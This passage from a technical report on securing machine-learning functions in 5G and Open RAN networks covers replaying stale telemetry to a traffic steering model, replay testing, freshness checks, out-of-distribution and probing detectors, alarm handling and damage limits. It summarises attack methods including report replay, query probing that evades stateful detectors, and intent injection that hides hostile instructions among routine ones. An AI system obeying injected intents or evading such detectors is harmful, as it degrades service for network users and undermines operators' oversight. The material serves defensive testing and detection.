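| None | 180 | 190 | 12 | 740 |
| First | 126 | 244 | 12 | 652 |
| Second | 88 | 282 | 12 | 576 |
| Third | 62 | 308 | 12 | 524 |

After three seconds, the network carries 29% less traffic, although cell A is now mostly empty. Devices in cell B get about 1.3 megabits per second each. The failure threshold suggested earlier is a loss of a fifth of total throughput. A single stale report causes a 12% loss, which would pass the test, but two in a row cause a 22% loss, which would fail. The tester therefore has to replay runs of reports as well as single ones.

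A fixed rule that moves devices to the least loaded neighbour would make the same mistake, so the example alone is not evidence against learned steering. A model with more inputs might do better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoS-Aware Load Balancing in 5G Cellular Networks* (Eskandarpour and Soleimani, 2025) describes a learned load balancer that also uses delay, packet loss, throughput and recent handovers. It adjusts how attractive a cell is in handover decisions, in small, limited steps. The extra inputs could contradict the false load figure, unless the attacker replays them too, and the limited steps would slow the damage. The load balancer's training simulation adds random noise to the measurements, but this prepares it poorly for a stale report, because noise tends to average out over several seconds and the stale report is wrong in the same direction every time.

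### Running a replay test

The tester first records the traffic, the resulting telemetry, the model's decisions and the state of the network. The recording should start early enough to include all the past data the model's inputs require. For example, if the model uses failed handovers from the past 15 minutes, the recording should start at least 15 minutes before the events of interest.

Next, the tester removes personal data by deleting the contents of calls and messages and replacing each subscriber and device identifier with a random one that stays the same throughout the recording. This isn't enough for movement data, because a trail of cells and times can identify someone without a name. Where the test needs only cell totals, the tester should keep only those. Where it needs individual devices, they can mix segments from several people's trails or move the trails to other streets. They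 should then run the cleaned recording through the model and check that its decisions haven't changed much, since the cleaning may have removed something that affects them.

The tester then replays the recording unchanged, from the same starting state. The decisions should match the originals. If 2% of them differ, the testbed itself causes differences of about that size, so a later change of 2% is weak evidence of a real effect.

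After that, they change one thing at a time:

| Change | Example for the steering function | What a new failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday's rush late on Sunday, or reports that arrive 1, 5, 30 or 300 seconds late | The model relies on usual hours or on current reports |
| Cell | The same rush in a cell with fewer frequency bands | It relies on the configuration of the original cell |
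| Order | The busiest ten minutes first instead of last | It relies on a familiar sequence |
| Rate | A 30-minute rush in 15 minutes | Its slower inputs can't keep up |

With five settings for each change, this takes 20 runs per recording, or five hours if each run lasts 15 minutes. Some failures will appear only when two changes occur together. Testing every pair of settings takes another 150 runs, and testing all four changes together takes 625. The tester will therefore probably want to combine only the changes that widened the gap on their own.

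To replay behaviour, the tester has to give new test subscriptions the recorded movements and data demands and let the testbed network produce fresh telemetry. Recorded telemetry would not change in response to the model's decisions, so Cell B would look idle however many devices the model sent there. Feeding in recorded telemetry is the right way to test a stale report, but it would make a test of the Sunday-night rush meaningless.

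Finally, the tester compares the decisions with reference answers, as in a barrage test. For replayed telemetry, the reference answers must be based on the true state of the network. If a simple rule that receives the same stale report does as badly as the model, the operator should fix the telemetry before retraining the model.

### Freshness checks and cross-checks

A freshness check rejects reports that are repeated or too old. The cell puts a sequence number and a timestamp in each report and protects both with an integrity code, since an attacker could otherwise rewrite them. The controller accepts the report only if its number is higher than the last one and its age is within a limit Δ:

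0 ≤ t_now − t_report ≤ Δ

The sequence number alone would stop repeated reports, but not a new report that an attacker has intercepted and delayed. For reports that arrive every second, Δ might be 1.5 seconds, to allow for transmission delays. If a cell gains ten devices a minute, a report 1.5 seconds old is wrong by a quarter of a device, while one five minutes old is wrong by 50.

Operators can't assume their equipment already does all this. According to *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), the sequence number in an E2 report is optional. The encrypted E2 link that Groen and colleagues tested rejects repeated packets, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the database after the report arrives.

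Timestamps also depend on trustworthy clocks. *End-to-End O-RAN Security Architecture, Threat Surface, Coverage* (2023) lists fake master clocks and deliberate delays to timing packets among the threats to base station equipment. If an attacker sets a cell's clock two seconds fast, a report held back for two seconds looks new. The controller can avoid relying on the cell's clock by sending the cell a fresh random number and requiring that number in the next protected report, but this adds a message each time.

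A compromised cell can defeat all of these checks by putting old figures in a new report. *Closing the Visibility Gap* (Yu, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) points out that a radio unit can pass authentication and still falsify its telemetry, and that integrity protection on its link to the rest of the base station is optional. The paper proposes a monitoring program that uses hardware-protected keys to sign a record of the unit's configuration and control commands. Each cycle takes about 200 milliseconds. The record could show that someone had switched off the link's protection, but not that a load figure was false.

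For that, the controller needs another source. In the example, cell A has just handed 54 devices to cell B, yet cell B still reports 12. A simple check is:

devices now ≈ devices before + arrivals − departures

The check needs a tolerance because some devices will go idle or switch off, but a discrepancy of more than 50 in one second is hard to explain innocently. The controller could also compare cell B's report with the speeds its devices are getting. The *Rogue Cell* study compares cells on a similar principle. An attacker who controls only one cell would have trouble keeping all these figures consistent, but one who can write to the whole database could replay a complete, consistent set from the same night.

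The arithmetic takes almost no time, but if neighbouring cells report once a second at different moments, the controller can wait up to a second for the matching report. Learned checks also need processing time. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues ran one on an open-source controller connected to an emulated network that reported every second (*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, 2025). The check took about 0.15 milliseconds per user record. Together with a quick scan of incoming messages for known attacks, it delayed the data by an average of 7.3 milliseconds for 50 users and 76.7 milliseconds for 500.

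Those delays fit easily into a one-second cycle. Checking one summary for each of the hypothetical operator's 1,000 cells would take around 150 milliseconds on a similar server. Checking 10,000 individual user records would take 1.5 seconds, so the operator would have to divide them among several servers. A function that acts every ten milliseconds couldn't wait even for the 500-user check. Alimohammadi and colleagues let the most urgent applications bypass the check and read the raw reports, so the fastest decisions have the least protection.

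The detector caught between 98% and 99.4% of false records and flagged no more than 0.02% of genuine ones. However, the attacks inflated the values by factors of 1.2 to 1.5, whereas a replayed report has normal values. The detector examines ten records at a time. If an attacker switched abruptly from current reports to old ones, the window would contain both for nine seconds, and the detector might notice the jump. From the tenth second, the window would hold ten genuine records in their original order. The detector might still notice the replay if the attacker left the old dates and times in the records. An attacker could avoid the jump by choosing a recording that starts close to the current values.

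### Replay experiments

The most detailed recent experiments concern Wi-Fi sensing, which infers what people are doing from how they disturb radio signals. 3GPP has studied similar uses of mobile networks, such as helping drones avoid collisions. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026), Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues replayed recorded movements in a static environment using a panel of 256 small reflectors, each with two states. They trained a neural network to predict how the panel's settings would change the radio channel, then searched for a sequence of settings that reproduced the recording.

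The target was a classifier that distinguished clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving, with 30 recordings of each. It identified 92% of genuine recordings correctly. It read 58% of the replays as the intended activity when the attacker had an antenna near the victim's devices, and 34% when the attacker had prepared everything on a copy of the set-up in another room. Guessing would give 20%. The 34% is weak evidence because results varied widely between test rounds (standard deviation 13.4 percentage points). The classifier also recognised only 46.7% of the genuine movements that the attacker recorded in the other room, so poor recordings explain much of the shortfall.

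Kortz and colleagues also shuffled the replayed samples in time without changing their values, and the share read as intended fell to about 20%. The order of the samples had therefore carried the information, which is a good reason to include order in a replay test.

In another experiment, researchers replayed the signal of a person breathing ten times a minute. Three published methods of measuring breathing returned rates of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths per minute. The attacker could listen to the same unencrypted Wi-Fi feedback that these methods use, and didn't need to know how any of them worked.

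These attacks didn't depend on gaps in training. The classifier had learned all five activities, and a sufficiently accurate replay would fool even a perfect one. But the attacker has to place a panel near the devices and update its settings if the surroundings change. In the laboratory tests, matching a recording was also harder across more antennas and a wider frequency band, which supports the use of cross-checks. Kortz and colleagues recommend cross-checks, encrypted feedback and changing frequency beyond the panel's range.

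Results on how well replay works against device identification vary between experiments. Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, simulated a classifier that decides whether a signal comes from one particular transmitter. It accepted 7.8% of random signals from another transmitter, 36.2% of replayed signals, and 76.2% of signals from a generative model that the attacker had trained to fool it. Replay is difficult partly because a radio adds its own imperfections to whatever it replays. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, address this by estimating the target device's imperfections and building new signals that contain them.

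*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) reports a success rate of 95.96% for plain replay. The laboratory setup had four legitimate transmitters, an access point that identified them, and an attacker about two metres from the access point. The model reached 99.95% accuracy in training, but at a different time and place it mistook one legitimate device for another 98.71% of the time. The paper attributes both these errors and the attacker's success to the model's failure to handle conditions outside its training data. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to an attack on an under-trained use case.

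The 95.96% figure calls for some caution. The model had only four possible outputs, all legitimate devices, so it had to identify any signal as one of them. The 2020 classifier could reject a signal, which may explain much of the difference. The 2025 paper did try rejecting low-confidence identifications, but found this insufficient. Its listed datasets also include the attacker's recordings but not the retransmitted signals as the access point received them, so the test may have left out the imperfections that a replaying radio adds.

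*Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (Bui, Trinh and Kim, 2025), a study of combined attacks on 6G AI, describes how replay might spread through a network. An attacker retransmits old sensing signals, a digital twin (a live virtual copy of the network) drifts from the network's real state, and a language model that relies on the twin makes bad decisions. The study didn't test this chain. Its one experiment attacked a language model that predicts the best position for an antenna with a movable radiating point. The attacker made calculated changes to the model's inputs and could observe the model's error while refining them. Accuracy fell from around 95% over successive attack periods. Because the experiment tested crafted inputs, it provides little evidence about whether replay would work or whether one failure would lead to the next.

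In network control, no published experiment appears to have replayed old, genuine telemetry to a learned steering, load-balancing or slicing function and measured what happened to users. Nor does anyone appear to have used properly authenticated phones to replay a crowd's behaviour at the wrong time or in the wrong cell. *KPI Poisoning* (2025) does analyse how altered performance reports could cause near-real-time controllers to make wrong decisions, and the *Rogue Cell* experiment showed that false reports can attract devices to a cell. An old report of an idle cell would probably have a similar effect if nothing checked its age.

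## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and probing in operation

Testing before release will miss some weak spots, so the operator also has to monitor the function in service. The operator needs to detect both single inputs that are unlike the training data and series of inputs that form a probing campaign. A detector built for one task can be useless for the other. For example, an unexpected crowd on a Sunday night produces unfamiliar inputs without any attack, while an attacker could learn a lot about the steering function from a thousand inputs that each look normal.

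### Scoring a single input

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data. The model's measured accuracy doesn't show how it will behave on such an input. Detectors usually calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The Mahalanobis distance is a common score. It measures how far an input x is from the average training input, allowing for how the measurements normally vary together:

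D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average training input, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones rise and fall together. Suppose the loads on a cell and its neighbour have a correlation of 0.9. If both loads are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1. If the cell's load is two standard deviations above average and its neighbour's is two below, D is about 8.9, although neither load is unusual on its own. The distance is therefore a reasonable check for a cell crowded with commuters and surrounded by quiet cells.

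It works less well when normal traffic doesn't form a single oval cloud. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) lists this limitation, along with errors in estimating Σ. If the training data has a busy daytime cluster and a quiet night-time cluster, the average lies in the empty space between them, so an unfamiliar input that falls there gets a low score.

A distance computed from a model's internal representations can also miss differences that those representations don't capture. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The distance gave a dog a higher score than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. In larger classifiers, using only the most informative features raised this rate by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best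 features depended on the kind of unfamiliar image, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

Another approach is to train several copies of the model from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree:

V(x) = (1/M) Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

M is the number of copies, fₘ(x) is copy m's answer, and f̄(x) is their average answer. If five copies of the steering model would move 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% and 13% of a cell's devices, the standard deviation (the square root of V) is 1.4 percentage points. If they would move 0%, 5%, 20%, 30% and 45%, it is 16.4 points, and the operator has good reason to doubt all five. However, copies trained on the same data can make the same mistake and therefore agree. They can also disagree about a familiar input, for example when two neighbouring cells are equally good choices. Disagreement also doesn't show which copy is wrong. Darabi and colleagues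 calculate the disagreement between two channel estimators, but choose between them by checking both against known reference signals.

A detector can also use an autoencoder, as the monitor in the *Rogue Cell* study does. The score is the reconstruction error:

E(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x̂ is the rebuilt input. The method depends on unfamiliar inputs being harder to rebuild, an assumption that *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) warns against relying on. According to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), autoencoders can accurately rebuild anomalies that lie between groups of normal data or beyond them. An autoencoder trained on weekday rushes and quiet Sundays might therefore rebuild a Sunday rush well.

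None of these scores comes with a natural threshold. A conformal p-value provides one by comparing a new input's score, s(x), with the scores of N normal inputs that the operator has set aside for calibration:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least s(x)) / (N + 1)

If the operator flags every input with a p-value of 0.001 or less, it will flag at most 0.1% of normal inputs on average. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) notes that the smallest possible p-value with N calibration inputs is 1/(N + 1), so this threshold needs at least 999 of them. With exactly 999, there is still a 14% chance that an unlucky calibration set will push the true false-alarm rate above 0.2%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses a threshold strict enough to keep the rate below its target with a chosen probability.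 More data also helps, since with 99,999 independent calibration inputs the true rate would usually be between 0.08% and 0.12%.

Converting a score to a p-value doesn't help the detector catch unfamiliar inputs that the score rates as normal. The p-value controls how often normal inputs cause alarms, but not how many unfamiliar ones the detector catches. Even the false-alarm guarantee fails if normal traffic has changed since calibration.

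All four methods measure how unfamiliar an input is, but a model can also fail on familiar inputs, as the guided searches described earlier showed. A stale load report can look normal too, so the operator still needs freshness checks.

### Detector trials on network data

Published detection rates for mobile networks are often very high, partly because many detectors train on labelled examples of the attack they will face. *ML-Enabled Open RAN*, a survey by Kirana, Keyela and colleagues (2026), includes a case study of this kind. They simulated a distributed flooding attack on an Open RAN and trained nine algorithms to detect it from the throughput, signal quality and service use of devices in several cells. Three algorithms that learned from labelled examples were more than 99.9% accurate. Isolation Forest, which uses no labels and looks for data points easy to separate from the rest, was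 62.39% accurate.

The survey's conclusion that the case study validates machine-learning detection of flooding is fair for simulated floods like those in the training data. But an operator is unlikely to have labelled examples of a barrage that targets an unknown gap, so the result without labels is more relevant here. That result comes from one simple method, and better methods that work without labels could do well. Labels didn't guarantee high accuracy either, since another algorithm that used them was only 80.48% accurate.

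A detector can also have high accuracy and still miss most abuse. *ANT* (2026), a benchmark for auditing the network traffic of AI agents, tested 13 detectors. All were more than 90% accurate, but over half caught less than 50% of the abusive traffic. This can happen when abuse is rare, since a detector that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate if 5% of samples are abusive. Four detectors caught nearly all attempts to break into websites but no cases of malicious code generation, whose traffic resembled that of ordinary code generation. Barrage traffic from real phones is similarly hard to detect because each connection is legitimate.

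*KPI-Aware Multimodal Anomaly Detection for 5G and Open RAN Telemetry* (Salavati, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Connecticut and Nokia, reports the most realistic recent trial, which used traffic from production 5G networks. Its detector forecasts each measurement and examines the forecast errors, and also uses a short text summary of the most important measurements.

The summary is needed because forecast errors miss two kinds of anomaly. The first is abnormal behaviour that has already started when the forecast begins, because a good forecasting model predicts more of the same and the error stays small. The second is a steady weak signal at the edge of a cell, which is as easy to forecast as a steady strong one beside the mast. Missing the first kind would be a serious weakness against an attacker who holds a cell in one bad state for an hour, since the forecasts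 might be wrong only at the start.

On the public data from the one-cell laboratory network described earlier, the detector caught 93% of abnormal windows while flagging 2.5% of normal ones. Two detectors that used only forecast errors caught 80% and 85% at the same false-alarm rate. About 97% of the new detector's alarms were correct, but half of the windows in this test were abnormal. If one window in 1,000 were abnormal and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 28 would be correct. Each window lasted 12.8 seconds, so the hypothetical operator's 1,000 cells would produce 6.75 million windows a day. At a 2.5% false-alarm rate, that would mean about 169,000 false alarms a day.

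For the production test, Salavati and colleagues took 116 recordings of real traffic and inserted eight kinds of abnormal traffic, including signalling floods, port scans and exact copies of earlier packets. The detector had an F1 score of 0.742, compared with 0.737 for one based on forecast errors alone, so the text summaries made little or no difference here. A simple rule that counted large forecast errors scored 0.615. All of these scores are uncertain because the test data contained few abnormal windows. Exact copies of packets are also easier to recognise than new traffic that follows an old pattern.

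Nokia runs the detector in shadow mode, where it logs scores but raises no alerts, so the trial can't show whether staff could use the detector's alarms. More broadly, *Detecting Control and Response Events for AI-Enabled Radio Access Networks* (2026) reports that no public dataset from an operating radio network combines synchronised telemetry with verified event labels. Researchers therefore usually have to simulate attacks or insert them into recordings, and it remains unclear how well their detectors would work in a live network.

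### Recognising a probing campaign

The operator has to keep a history of inputs to detect probing. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this approach for attacks that repeatedly query a model to find an input that fools it. These attacks tend to send many similar inputs because each attempt slightly changes an earlier one.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual parts of these detectors. A feature extractor, H, turns each query into a short description, and the detector stores the descriptions. It then raises an alarm if a new query x is too close to any stored query q:

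min over stored q of d(H(x), H(q)) < τ

Here d is a measure of distance and τ is the threshold. A looser threshold catches more attackers but also flags more harmless repetition.

Keeping and comparing queries can take a lot of storage and computation. If the hypothetical operator compared each new summary with a week of history from the same cell, it would make about 605 million comparisons a second across the network. *Blacklight* (2020) reduces this work by giving each query a set of short fingerprints, which a computer can look up quickly. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes another method, which counts how many of an account's queries fall close to the point where the model would change its answer. But an attacker who has reached that point may be close to succeeding. Some history-based detectors stopped nearly every attack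 in their original tests, but *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that adaptive attackers have since evaded detectors of this kind.

Detectors that search for similar queries would work badly on steering telemetry. Successive frames from a security camera can trigger them because the frames are nearly identical, and successive one-second summaries of a cell are nearly identical too. The detectors could also miss the start of a barrage, which may consist of widely varied traffic.

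The operator could instead look for repeated returns to rare conditions. Suppose a combination in the coverage table occurs naturally in one decision in a million. If occurrences were independent, the chance of three or more in the same cell within an hour would be about 8 in a billion, or one false alert in 15 years across 1,000 cells. Watching 1,000 such combinations would raise the rate to about one false alert every five days. Real conditions last for more than a second and can span several decisions, so the operator would have to count separate episodes instead. Even these could cluster for reasons unrelated to an attack.

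Systematic variation in the inputs may also be a sign of probing. In ordinary traffic, the number of devices, the load and the number of handovers tend to change together, so someone may be testing the function if one rises in regular steps while the others stay almost constant. These checks are plausible, but no published trial appears to have used them on a mobile network function.

History-based detection is harder when the attacker uses many devices. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) assumes for simplicity that all of an attacker's queries come from one user. If 100 devices shared 1,000 queries equally, each account would show only ten. Account histories also suit the steering function poorly, because each query summarizes everyone in the cell. The operator should therefore keep the main history by cell and use device records to look for groups of devices.

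For example, the operator could identify ten unusual episodes in one cell and check which devices were present each time. A device that spends 5% of its time in the cell has about a 2 in 100 billion chance of being there by coincidence for at least nine of the ten. If 20 devices all match, they probably have something in common. That could be an attacker, but it could also be a work shift or a season ticket to the local stadium. The check requires the operator to keep records of where its customers have been, so it should limit who can search them and how long it keeps them.

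Detecting slow campaigns requires a longer history. The survey *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hussain, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) suggests using minute-scale records for these campaigns and much faster telemetry for urgent threats. One summary per cell per minute would cut the hypothetical operator's history from 86.4 million entries a day to 1.44 million, although averaging over a minute could hide changes that last only a few seconds.

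### Hostile instructions to the network

A 2026 study of intent injection by researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs provides some evidence that reading requests in sequence helps. An intent is an instruction that states an operator's goal, such as giving priority to emergency calls, and software turns it into network settings. In an intent injection attack, someone with a stolen access key hides hostile instructions among routine ones. *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* (Markovic, 2026) reports on the study.

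The researchers created 1,100 intents, partly with the help of a large language model. They wrote 20 hostile intents and made nine variants of each. They timed the hostile intents to arrive at a fixed average pace, at random, or at an increasing or decreasing rate. Their detectors examined runs of up to six consecutive requests and flagged suspicious ones for a person to review.

A detector trained on labelled examples caught about 75% to 96% of the runs containing hostile requests, depending on the arrival pattern. A detector trained only on normal activity did best in three of the four patterns but missed about a third of the hostile runs when requests arrived at a fixed pace. An earlier detector that judged requests one at a time caught roughly 50% to 60% of hostile cases. A rule based on 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10%, so obvious keywords can't explain the other detectors'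 results.

These figures make the comparison between runs and single requests look clearer than it is. A run can contain several hostile requests, which gives the detector more than one chance to catch it, and the reviewer then has up to six requests to read. Hostile requests were also very common in the data. After the researchers relabelled 40 hostile intents as harmless and 90 harmless ones as hostile to represent ambiguous cases, about 250 of the 1,100 intents were labelled hostile. If intents appeared in random order in those proportions, 79% of all runs of six would contain at least one labelled hostile, and a detector that flagged every run would usually be right. Hostile intents would presumably be much rarer in a working network, where flagging everything would be useless.

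### The cost of false alarms

The hypothetical steering function makes 86.4 million decisions a day. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that checked each decision would raise 86,400 false alarms a day, or one every second. If an engineer took five minutes to investigate each alarm, the operator would need 900 engineers working eight-hour shifts.

The false alarms would also make the real ones harder to notice. If an attacker held one cell in an unfamiliar situation for an hour and the detector flagged 90% of the 3,600 inputs, those 3,240 alarms would be less than 4% of the day's total. But that cell would otherwise have only three or four false alarms in an hour, so the attack would be obvious to anyone who sorted the alarms by cell and time.

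The operator can therefore combine all alarms from one cell within five minutes into a group, and show the group to an engineer only if it contains enough alarms. How much this helps depends on whether false alarms are independent or come in bursts. In the table, the bursts last one minute and consist of 60 consecutive alarms:

| Alarms needed in one cell within five minutes | False groups a day if alarms are independent | False groups a day if alarms come in bursts | Average delay if the detector flags 90% of attack inputs | Average delay if it flags 2% |
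|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74,600 | 1,440 | 1 second | 50 seconds |
| 3 | 1,040 | 1,440 | 3 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| 5 | 5 | 1,440 | 6 seconds | 4 minutes |

(The figures count a burst that crosses from one five-minute period into the next only once, and the delays assume that the count doesn't restart during the attack.)

If false alarms are independent, combining them into groups does little by itself, but also requiring five alarms per group removes nearly all of them. If they come in bursts, combining them cuts the workload by a factor of 60, and raising the requirement from one alarm to five doesn't help. Bursts are more realistic because conditions in a cell change little from one second to the next. The operator would then still need 15 engineers to investigate 1,440 groups a day.

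Grouping alarms by area and source can reduce the workload further. If each burst affected ten neighbouring cells, treating their alarms as one event would leave 144 groups a day, or about 12 hours of work. Alarms from distant cells might share a recent software update, which would suggest a fault, or the same set of visiting devices, which would need further investigation. But if the operator waits a minute to see which cells are involved, the function makes another 60 decisions in each cell. A broad group can also hide an attack in a cell that already has a known fault.

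A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids fixed five-minute periods. It adds up how far recent scores exceed an allowance k, and never falls below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

The detector raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. Suppose normal scores are around 1, k is 1.5 and h is 5. An isolated score of 4 raises C to 2.5, and C falls back to zero within five seconds. If the score rises to 2 and stays there, C grows by 0.5 a second and triggers an alarm after 11 seconds. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

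Darabi and colleagues tested a CUSUM detector on estimates of a radio model's error. With 100 windows of calibration data, it met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 simulated cases. A calibration method that allowed for more extreme scores raised this to 128 cases, and also doubling the calibration data raised it to all 135. The simulation drew new devices for each window, which made the windows roughly independent. Darabi and colleagues point out that successive windows from the same device would not be independent, so an operator would have to check the false-alarm rate on its own traffic.

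Sending traffic to a detector in the cloud adds another delay, which Hussain and colleagues put at 80 to 120 milliseconds. That is short enough for the steering function but too long for the fastest functions.

### When the unfamiliar traffic is genuine

Disasters, stadium crowds and network faults all produce unfamiliar inputs, just when people most need the network to work. Even if a detector correctly flags such an input as unfamiliar, staff can wrongly assume that the network is under attack.

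These events can also produce far more alarms than an ordinary day. If a major match made the inputs from 20 cells unfamiliar for three hours, a detector that flagged all of them would raise 216,000 alarms. A power cut affecting 200 cells for six hours would cause 4.32 million, equal to the false alarms from 50 ordinary days. Grouping by area could combine the alarms from either event into a single incident, but staff would then have trouble noticing a separate attack among them.

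Even a routine change can overwhelm a detector, as Yu and colleagues found when they added a cell to their test network. An operator can warn staff about planned changes, but not about unexpected events such as earthquakes.

Adding data from past crowds and power cuts to the calibration set would reduce these alarms, but it could also make the detector accept an attacker's imitation of a crowd. Including the time, the place and the state of neighbouring cells would help the detector reject imitations at the wrong time or place, though the first real crowd to gather somewhere new could still trigger a false alarm.

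Information from outside the telemetry is often more useful. A football match, a weather warning or a failed power supply can explain a sudden change. Device histories may help too, since a crowd of phones that have used the network for years is less suspicious than 100 subscriptions activated the same week. Neither is conclusive, because an attacker could time an attack for the day of a match, and many of the new devices after a disaster could belong to rescue workers.

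The operator should also check whether the function is making bad decisions. For steering, it could compare devices' service before and after the function moved them, and also look at similar devices that weren't moved. This takes time, and service can change for unrelated reasons. But the operator has little reason to interfere with a sudden crowd that is getting good service. If service is poor, the function needs attention whether or not the cause was deliberate. When unfamiliar traffic raises an alarm, the operator should therefore check the function's decisions before blocking the phones involved.

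## Limiting the damage and repairing the model

Tests and detectors will miss some weak spots, so the operator has to limit the harm from bad decisions even before their cause is known. Repairing the model takes longer, and a hasty repair can make it worse.

### Limits on what the model can do

The simplest protection is a cap on how much the model can change at once. In the earlier example of a stale report, the steering function believed that a full neighbour was idle, and pushed 30% of cell A's devices towards it every second. The table compares that with two tighter limits, supposing that the false report continues and nobody intervenes:

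| Devices that can leave cell A | Traffic lost by the end of the first minute | Time until a fifth of traffic is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% at each decision | 46% | 2 seconds |
| 5% at each decision | 44% | 13 seconds |
| 10% in any minute | 2% | Just over 5 minutes |

Capping each decision achieves little, because the function makes another one a second later. A cap over a longer period gives the operator time to notice the harm, though it still builds up eventually. This cap also slows the function when speed matters. If cell A's equipment were failing, the function would need about six minutes to move half of the cell's devices under the strictest limit. The operator could therefore lift the limit when a separate equipment alarm confirms the fault.

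Software outside the model's own application should enforce these limits, because a faulty or compromised steering xApp can ignore a cap that it enforces itself. Grottendieck's *Security of xApps*, a Deutsche Telekom presentation, describes near-real-time controllers that grant an xApp whatever permissions it requests without further checks. Separate enforcement also helps when applications conflict, for example when an energy-saving rApp switches off the cell that the steering function has just filled. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* includes a study of such conflicts between the services that rApps use.

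A limit can also depend on how confident the model is. SNS JU's *AI/ML Frameworks for smart networks and services*, a 2026 white paper from the European Union's research partnership on networks, suggests that a resource allocator could reserve extra capacity when confidence in a congestion forecast is low. It also proposes testing each decision in a digital twin before applying it to the network. Both ideas help with some failures, but a fixed cap still works when the model is confident and wrong about an unfamiliar input, or when the twin receives the same stale report and also treats the full cell as idle.

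### Limits on influence and feedback

The operator can also make it harder for one source to change the model's inputs by using medians or similar statistics instead of averages. Suppose an attacker controls 20 of the 220 phones in a cell and makes them falsely report a data rate of zero, while the rest report 2 megabits per second. The average falls by 9%, but the median doesn't change. At night, when the cell has only 30 phones, the same 20 phones bring the median to zero. These statistics protect the busy hours much better than the quiet ones.

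They are also unsuitable when the attack traffic is real. If the attacker's phones are using half of a cell's capacity, a model that excludes their traffic will underestimate the load. The operator should instead limit the phones themselves, for example by capping each device's share of a busy cell or the number of times it can reconnect in a minute. This reduces how far the attacker can vary the model queries, but not the number of queries.

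Outsiders learn less if the operator gives them coarser information. An analytics customer who receives five-minute averages gets 12 readings an hour instead of 3,600. Random variation in the decisions also helps, as the slicing experiments found, but an attacker can average it out with enough repetition. If the operator varies the share of devices moved by about ten percentage points, an attacker who recreates the same situation 100 times can still estimate the average share to within one point. The variation also makes some decisions worse for ordinary users. Coarser information and random variation cannot hide a lost connection from the phone's owner.

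### What the standards specify

When limits aren't enough, the operator has to stop the model from controlling the network. Release 19 of the 3GPP standards, whose core radio work finished in 2025, covers models that predict beams, radio channels and device positions. Its work plan calls for signalling to select, activate, switch and deactivate models, to monitor their performance, and to fall back to a conventional procedure. Release 20 extends this to pairs of models, one on the phone that compresses a channel report and one at the base station that reconstructs it. If only one switches to a new version, the base station may reconstruct the report incorrectly.

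Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, propose splitting these tasks between two control loops. A fast loop in the radio network monitors the model and can switch or deactivate it, or fall back temporarily. A slower loop in the management system handles retraining, validation and replacement.

The standard for the slower loop is ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), which republishes a 3GPP specification. Its main provisions are:

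- The operator can request tests of a model and set the performance it must reach.
- The operator can run the model in an emulated network before live use, although this step is optional.
- If the system loads new models automatically, the operator can set conditions, such as a minimum test score and permitted hours.
- The operator can activate or deactivate each loaded model separately.
- The system should register each version with its intended function and environment, so that the operator can retrieve a suitable one if conditions suddenly change.
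- For models that learn by trial and error, the operator can restrict which settings they explore and which parts of the network they affect during training.

*AI/ML Management* (Al-Kanani and Yao, 2025) summarises the same sequence as training, testing, emulation, deployment and inference. 3GPP defines deactivation as disabling a function's ability to run its model, so an operator that followed the whole sequence would still have to design its own fallback to control steering in the cell afterwards.

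O-RAN's recent work mostly concerns the security of the components around the model. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026), ETSI and the American standards body ATIS published O-RAN's four main security documents in 2025, covering requirements, protocols, tests and threats. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *76 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2025* includes a technical report on resilience, which studies failure scenarios and possible solutions.

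A network may not switch a model off in time because performance monitoring can miss when the model stops being suitable. Huang and colleagues simulated a device moving from an area of small street-level cells to one of large rooftop cells, while the network kept using the model trained for the small cells. The model's score could rise after the move because the new radio channel was simpler, yet switching to the right model improved the score by about another 10%. A threshold on the score alone would not have triggered an alarm, so the monitor also has to check whether conditions have changed or how well another model would have performed.

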